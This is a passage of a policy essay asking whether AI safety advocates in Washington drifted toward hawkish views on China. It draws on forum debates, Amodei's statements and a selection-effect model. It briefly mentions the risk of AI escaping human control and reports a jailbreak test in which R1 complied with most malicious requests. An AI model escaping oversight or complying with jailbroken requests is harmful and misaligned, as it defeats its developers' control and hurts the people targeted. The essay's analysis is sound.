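There is much less evidence about the advocates. None of these studies measured environmentalists' beliefs before and after they took up security language. *Securitising Climate Change* (2013) comes closest, claiming that the link between climate change and conflict, which Deudney had doubted, had become a "doxa" of climate policy, something people in the field take for granted. Campaigners may have repeated it until they believed it, but researchers had also spent two decades publishing evidence for it, and people from the security world had joined the field. The Center for a New American Security, for example, ran a natural resources programme whose ideas came from the first wave of environmental-security writing, according to its report *Reading Old Magazines* (2009).

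### A case without evident drift

Security language does not appear to reliably pull people away from cooperation. Al Gore was using it about the climate by 1989, and he and his allies in Congress used it to argue for an international agreement. As vice president, he was still pressing for one in the Kyoto years. In January 2009 Senator John Kerry called climate change a profound threat to national security and, in the same remarks, looked forward to a treaty at Copenhagen. Barack Obama described it as a security threat in 2008, and in 2014 his administration agreed with China that both countries would limit their emissions.

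This record covers only public positions, so it can't rule out private changes of mind. It is also a fairly easy test, because nobody could defeat climate change by getting ahead of a rival. In the congressional debates of the 1990s that von Lucke studied, speakers mostly described a danger to individuals or the whole planet, and much less often a threat to American territory. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that all security language causes drift, but it provides little evidence about language built around an enemy. ControlAI's British campaign, which names no rival state, is closer to Gore's approach than American advocacy for chip controls is.

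### How far the comparison with AI holds

Deudney's four objections apply differently to two of the dangers that AI safety advocates talk about. The judgements in the table are based on his argument, but he did not make them.

| Deudney's objection to the security label | A rival state uses AI as a weapon | Humans lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The harm isn't organised violence | Doesn't apply | Applies in part, since an AI could attack people though no state ordered it |
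| The problem isn't national | Doesn't apply | Applies, since everyone is at risk and many of the leading developers are American |
| Nobody intends the harm | Doesn't apply | Applies to the developers |
| Armies are the wrong organisations to deal with it | Mostly doesn't apply | Applies in part, since they can guard model weights but their secrecy hinders shared safety research |

Security language therefore fits an advocate's warning about Chinese cyberweapons. The problem Deudney foresaw arises when advocates use the same language to express the fear of losing control of AI, because it directs attention to a foreign enemy when the accident could happen at home. Critics already make a similar complaint about talk of an "AI cold war" between the United States and China. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews their arguments that such talk exaggerates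 China's abilities, feeds militarisation and undermines cooperation.

AI safety advocates differ most from these other groups in what they believed at the start. Cohn had to learn to think like a strategist, and an environmentalist who began to see forests as military assets would have changed their views. Many AI safety advocates thought AI could be militarily decisive before they had much to do with Washington. Bostrom was writing about a decisive strategic advantage by 2014, five years before CSET opened, and Matheny had worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. When such people tell a senator that AI could decide who dominates the world, they may be repeating what they already believed. Evidence that their views had drifted would have to concern narrower beliefs, such as their confidence that China is racing or that an American victory would be safe.

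AI safety advocates could also be easier to persuade because they already feared that someone would gain a decisive lead. Cohn knew she was entering an unfamiliar community and was on her guard, at least at first. An advocate who already has this fear needs to accept only one more premise, that China is about to take the lead, and may not notice accepting it.

Governments can also respond very differently to warnings about climate change and AI. A defence department that worries about rising seas builds walls around its naval bases, and has no reason to speed up warming to compete with China. One that worries about losing an AI race can try to build the more powerful system first, which many of the advocates set out to prevent.

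## Direct evidence that advocates' beliefs changed

On 19 November 2024, a commission advised Congress to start a Manhattan Project for AGI, and effective altruists began arguing online about whether some of their colleagues had wanted one. Ben West opened the discussion in *Ben_West's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he has kept on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2021. He wrote that he used to find it silly to worry that talking about AI's power might set off an arms race, because defence leaders obviously wouldn't listen to "some random internet charity nerds". Now they seemed to be listening, he wrote, citing Aschenbrenner's essay as an example.

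Over the next three days, people replied with their impressions of what advocates in Washington really thought about China. These replies are the closest thing to testimony that the advocates' beliefs changed, although most of the people who replied were describing someone else's beliefs.

### What Habryka had heard

Michael Dickens thought the commission had ignored effective altruists, or heard only what it wanted to hear. He wrote that nearly everyone working on AI safety seemed to agree that arms races were bad and that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend, was the greater danger.

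Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong from California, was less sure. He had heard that a substantial part of the policy world around Open Philanthropy had been quite hawkish for years, and that several of its leaders broadly agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. Dickens then suggested that most effective altruists might disagree with policy staff and company leaders about this. Habryka agreed, and said hawkishness was "an opinion that people mostly adopted after spending a bunch of time in DC". His best explanation was that seeming friendly to China is very damaging for people who work in governance. They find it especially hard to say both that AI will be very powerful and that beating China to it is not urgent, so he thought they had started to adopt views that fitted in better.

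He told readers to take the rumours with "a double-dose of salt" and put the odds that they were true at about 50%. He also asked Matheny, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky to say where they stood. None of them replied in the thread. Habryka wasn't sure of his explanation either. He granted that some arguments for beating China were decent, though he thought most of them assumed that AI would be fairly easy to align.

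Habryka's 50% estimate applies to the rumour that these leaders were hawkish. He gave no odds or examples for the separate claim that Washington made them hawkish. They could have been hawkish for years because they already held those views when they arrived.

### A victory as bad as extinction

Dickens and Habryka also discussed what a hawk who fears AI would have to believe. Dickens wrote that pushing for an arms race is wrong even if there is only a 5% chance that alignment is hard. Habryka replied that this depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. He thought most of the hawks he had in mind considered an AI that faithfully served China's values about as bad as one that went catastrophically wrong.

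Such a person's C and V are equal, so they cancel out in the formula from the beginning, and racing is worse only if a is greater than b. If racing raises the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points and lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by six, they should favor racing. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe should favor racing, given the same five-point increase, only if it lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by more than ten points.

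Dickens found the hawks' view unreasonable, because China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly having good experiences. Habryka agreed, but said the view was fairly common among effective altruists in AI policy. If Habryka is right, many of them hold one of the two beliefs that can make racing attractive to someone who fears extinction. Nobody in the thread claimed to know when those people came to hold it. People in these circles were discussing permanent totalitarian rule long before CSET opened. A 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited has a chapter about it.

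### Did the advocates move, or everyone else?

A user called Dicentra remembered CSET differently, saying that under Matheny it was known in Washington for opposing escalation with China. Dicentra said effective altruists had helped CSET debunk exaggerated claims about Chinese AI, partly for fear that the claims would encourage a race. Dicentra conceded that some of the same people supported export controls, but thought this was partly because the controls would set China back without bringing the United States closer to AGI.

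Habryka considered export controls a central example of hawkishness, because everything he had read in favour of them was about beating China. The two were therefore partly disagreeing about what "hawkishness" meant. They also disagreed about whether advocates wanted America to go faster. Habryka's sense was that many did, and at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas he had heard very hawkish opinions from people worried about extinction. He also credited Toner with writing a lot against hawkishness.

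Another user, AGB, doubted that ordinary effective altruists had always been doves. AGB remembered "beat China" arguments as much more common among them two to four years earlier, and as the mainstream view just before ChatGPT came out. Policy staff who sounded hawkish in 2024 might therefore have brought the movement's earlier view to Washington and kept it while others in the movement changed their minds. This is almost the reverse of Habryka's account, since the people whose beliefs changed would be those who didn't go to Washington.

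AGB's evidence was an August 2022 post by Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read. Alexander called China the biggest problem with regulating American AI companies. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He thought an agreement with China sounded really hard to get. But when he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point. The policy people in this anecdote were more hopeful about diplomacy than Alexander was, which complicates both Habryka's position and AGB's.

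West said his memories differed from AGB's. He guessed that this was because he spent more time around people who are very pessimistic about AI, who tend to see a race as a fight over who gets to eat a poisoned banana first. A weakness of the whole exchange is that everyone in it was generalising from the people they happened to know, and nobody cited a survey of what AI policy staff think about China.

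### More hawks without a change of mind

Habryka may be right that experienced people in Washington are more hawkish but wrong about why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 AI safety advocates go to work there and 30 of them are hawkish. The hawks get jobs and promotions more easily, so five years later 27 of the 30 are still in Washington, compared with only 18 of the other 70.

| | At the start | Stayed | Left |
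|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Not hawkish | 70 | 18 | 52 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Hawkish share | 30% | 60% | 5% |

All 100 advocates still believe what they believed when they arrived in Washington, but after five years the hawkish share of those still there has doubled because 55 people left. Someone who visited only at the start and end of that period might conclude that Washington had changed people's minds. To learn that it hadn't, they would have to find the people who left.

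The example depends on a strong filter, because the hawks in it are 3.5 times as likely to stay as the others. That multiplies the odds of hawks to others by 3.5, from about 0.43 (30 to 70) to 1.5, which raises the hawks' share from 30% to 60%. If hawks were only 1.5 times as likely to stay, their share would rise to 39%. But people in policy careers pass through several filters. If hiring, promotion and the decision to stay each favoured hawks by 1.5 to 1, the three together would raise their share to 59%.

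People who have spent a long time in Washington are the ones who stayed, so comparing them with newcomers will show the effect of these filters even if nobody has changed their mind. Measuring how much beliefs change would require following the same people for several years, including those who leave, and asking them anonymously about each of the four beliefs behind the case for racing.

### Dario Amodei from 2017 to 2026

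Amodei has spoken publicly about AI and China for long enough that his statements can be compared. His 2017 warning that a race could create a "perfect storm" was about accidents, and it doesn't show who he wanted to win. He may not have thought of China as a serious contender. In 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Robert Wiblin was listing organisations where people could work on advanced AI and asked whether there were any in China. Amodei said he wasn't aware of any. But he was already meeting people from the security world. That November he spoke about AI safety in Washington at CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017), whose organisers wanted the United States to find opportunities to "stay ahead of competitors".

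By October 2024 he was arguing for a lead himself. In the essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which is mostly about AI's potential benefits, he suggested that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. They would do this by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries and by scaling up quickly, which amounts to racing.

In February 2025, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, asked Amodei how someone who had warned about racing came to support export controls. Amodei answered that the two positions weren't really opposed. If the United States and China were neck and neck, he said, both would have every reason to keep advancing the technology. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. He expected to need some acceleration too, but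 argued that it would leave less time for care, while export controls would widen the lead without taking away that time.

He was sceptical that China would cooperate but thought the United States should try, and he guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. He told safety advocates who want a pause that their first task should be to produce really strong evidence that AI endangers every country, because such evidence could change the situation.

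Amodei also denied having changed his mind. He said he had long felt that America needed to stay ahead, and that this was "just the first time I'm talking about it". It was not literally the first time, because he had made the case in his essay four months earlier. But Habryka gives some support to the claim that Amodei had long held this view. Habryka had heard from many people that Amodei had always been very hawkish, and that "needing to beat China" was one of Anthropic's main justifications for building more capable models. He was about 80% confident of this. If this is right, Amodei was hawkish for years but said little about it, perhaps because his friends in AI safety would have disliked it. Critics of the movement usually suspect the opposite, that its members sound more hawkish than they are.

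People don't reliably remember their past opinions, however. In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own views. Students whose opinions changed tended to remember having held the new opinion all along. Amodei may be right about himself, but he would probably say much the same if his views had changed.

His language was sharper in January 2026. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". At Davos that month, he compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, *Anthropic CEO*, 2026). He also discussed how competition between countries prevents a coordinated slowdown, according to *The Day After AGI*, Digital Watch's summary of one Davos session.

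Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, tighter controls help democracies gain a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese companies keep pace by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Anthropic repeats the worry that a close race would discourage safety measures, and supports talks with Chinese experts. It also objects to the word "race", because there is no finish line.

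But the paper gives the lead a different purpose from the one Amodei described in 2025. In the paper, a lead would let democracies set the rules for AI, deter aggression and bargain with Beijing. The paper doesn't commit American companies to using any of that lead to slow down. Anthropic discusses biological weapons and hacking but not an AI that escapes its makers' control, and it asks democracies to adopt AI faster. Four months later Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, though someone who read only this paper could reasonably conclude that he had come to support racing.

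Anthropic's conduct has been mixed too. In March 2025, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that his company had delayed releasing Claude partly to avoid starting a race, and that the delay had cost it commercially. But in February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

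Amodei has also been inconsistent about regulation, or at least has emphasized different things at different times. He told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to argue that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. Later that year, in a statement on American leadership in AI, he defended SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures, and denied that such rules were the real risk to America's lead. The two statements are compatible, since publishing a document takes little time, but someone who cared only about speed would have had no reason to support the law.

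The table sorts his statements by the four beliefs behind the case for racing.

| Belief | In 2017 | In 2025 and 2026 | Did it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is a serious contender | Knew of no Chinese group to mention | China is the country most likely to overtake America | Yes, as Chinese AI improved |
| A Chinese lead would be terrible | Unclear | It would pose a grave danger | Unknown |
| Racing makes accidents more likely | A race could be a "perfect storm" | A close race discourages caution | No visible change |
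| An agreement is feasible | Unclear | Unlikely, but worth trying for | Unknown |

His beliefs changed most clearly where he had the most new evidence. He has kept saying that races are dangerous, so there is no sign that he talked himself out of that fear. The most important evidence would be his view in 2017 of a Chinese victory, but his warning that year doesn't show what that view was.

### Karnofsky's two frames

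In 2021, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky described two ways of thinking about advanced AI. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people build it hastily and carelessly, so countries and companies should cooperate and avoid races. In the "competition" frame, who builds it first matters most, so the right side should hurry. He wrote that actions that look helpful in one frame often look harmful in the other, and that he felt drawn to both.

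Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition by default. It is easier to fear a rival than a badly designed machine, and helping one's own side build AI is exciting and often lucrative, but neither of these is evidence about China. He was therefore predicting something very like belief drift, while he helped run the organisation that paid for much of the movement's work in Washington.

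The two frames help describe a partial change, because an advocate can move from one to the other without giving up any particular belief. Cohn similarly stopped thinking about the victims of nuclear war without deciding that they didn't matter. Anthropic wrote its May 2026 paper almost entirely in the competition frame, while Amodei's essays that September combined the two.

Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and her brother Dario is chief executive. His move shows how few people are involved. A funder, a chief executive and a president who are family could easily come to share a view of China without much influence from Washington. The move doesn't reveal which frame Karnofsky prefers, because people join Anthropic both to make AI safer and to keep a careful developer in the lead.

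### People who didn't become hawks

Jeffrey Ding, the scholar of Chinese AI whom Matheny relied on in 2019, still thinks Americans misjudge China. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he compared Anthropic's May paper to religious dogma and disputed seven of its assumptions. The first was that transformative AI will arrive within two years, which makes current government decisions seem decisive.

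Ding is a political scientist, not a safety campaigner, and had less reason than most advocates to fear a decisive strategic advantage. Toner is closer to the AI safety movement and supports export controls, but she has also played down fears of falling behind China.

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, from a newer group called AI Futures Project, lists preparing to coordinate with adversaries as one of two core priorities for the United States. The group also wants a registry of chips and a kit that would limit data centres to running AI models instead of training them. Both would help check whether countries were keeping an agreement.

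Ding and Toner show that advocates can work on China policy for years without becoming hawks. But their expertise on China gives them protection that a junior fellow can't count on. Both have also spent years arguing that Americans exaggerate China's strength, so the theory of self-persuasion would predict that they stay dovish.

### Testing the five explanations

Some of what Amodei and Anthropic have said is strategic. The May paper praises the Trump administration's policies and leaves out the fear that would have interested officials least. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the paper's timing "no coincidence". But strategy doesn't explain Habryka's rumours, which are about what advocates say to one another. Advocates who sound hawkish only to please officials should sound less so among friends. Duleba of MIRI described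 something closer to that when she wrote that many staff at other organisations privately share her institute's fears. She and Habryka may both be right, because a person can fear both extinction and a Chinese victory.

There is no good evidence that self-persuasion in particular changed advocates' beliefs. Amodei says he held his view for years before he argued for it in public, whereas self-persuasion would require the arguing to come first. However, he may be misremembering, or he could have been arguing for it inside the company earlier. The obvious test would be to compare advocates who wrote many memos about China with colleagues who wrote few. Nobody in the forum exchange offered such a comparison, and the small effects found in experiments don't show that self-persuasion happened among these advocates.

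Habryka thinks people changed because of social pressure, to avoid the consequences of disagreeing, and not because they had argued for something. If he is right, at least some of them should become less hawkish after leaving Washington. Nobody in the thread, including Habryka, described a person who had. The hawkish talk in Las Vegas is ambiguous evidence, since a security conference may have similar social rules to Washington or attract people who are already hawkish.

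Selection would produce the pattern Habryka noticed even without pressure. It probably operates in companies too. Dickens pointed out that people who start companies to build AGI must already believe that building it is right. The views of Anthropic's founders are therefore a poor guide to how the average advocate's views have changed.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is the most obvious event that could reasonably have changed advocates' beliefs, and it did change some minds. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post, lists confident predictions that now look bad, including one by the safety campaigner Connor Leahy that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. In *A Cold War Model for AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) called R1 "a dangerous inflection point". Amodei thought people were overreacting, because the model was about as cheap as he would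 have expected by then and he had been following DeepSeek for over a year, but he still said R1 made export controls more important.

R1 came too late to explain the hawkishness Habryka described, which was already years old in November 2024. It also came after Amodei had called for a democratic lead. As a reader of the forum post objected, people had been wrong to think China was too far behind to matter, but this didn't prove that a Western slowdown would be pointless because China wouldn't follow.

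Other evidence could have changed a reasonable person's mind earlier, or on other points. Anthropic cites the surveillance of Xinjiang, which bears on how bad a Chinese lead would be. It also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreak, a version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are reasons to think a Chinese lead would be less safe. Ding complains that Anthropic won't consider evidence on the other side. If so, this would be a case of one-sided search.

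Commercial interest could be behind several of these explanations. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, blames Amodei's haste partly on profit and partly on a childlike view of the world as a battle between democracies and autocracies. The profit motive fits the timing, because Amodei worked for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, when he warned about races in 2017, and he now runs a company that competes with Chinese ones. Fewer chips for China would weaken those competitors, a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's models from copying, and promoting American AI abroad would help its sales. But Anthropic also supported a law that regulates it and, by Amodei's account, gave up revenue to avoid starting a race.

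A belief can be sincere even if it suits a company. If Habryka is right that Anthropic justified its work partly by the need to beat China, that belief also gave people at the company who feared powerful AI a reason to build it. In the Harrison experiments, an incentive alone changed what people thought. Amodei has had a much larger incentive for much longer, but he still expresses fear of a race.
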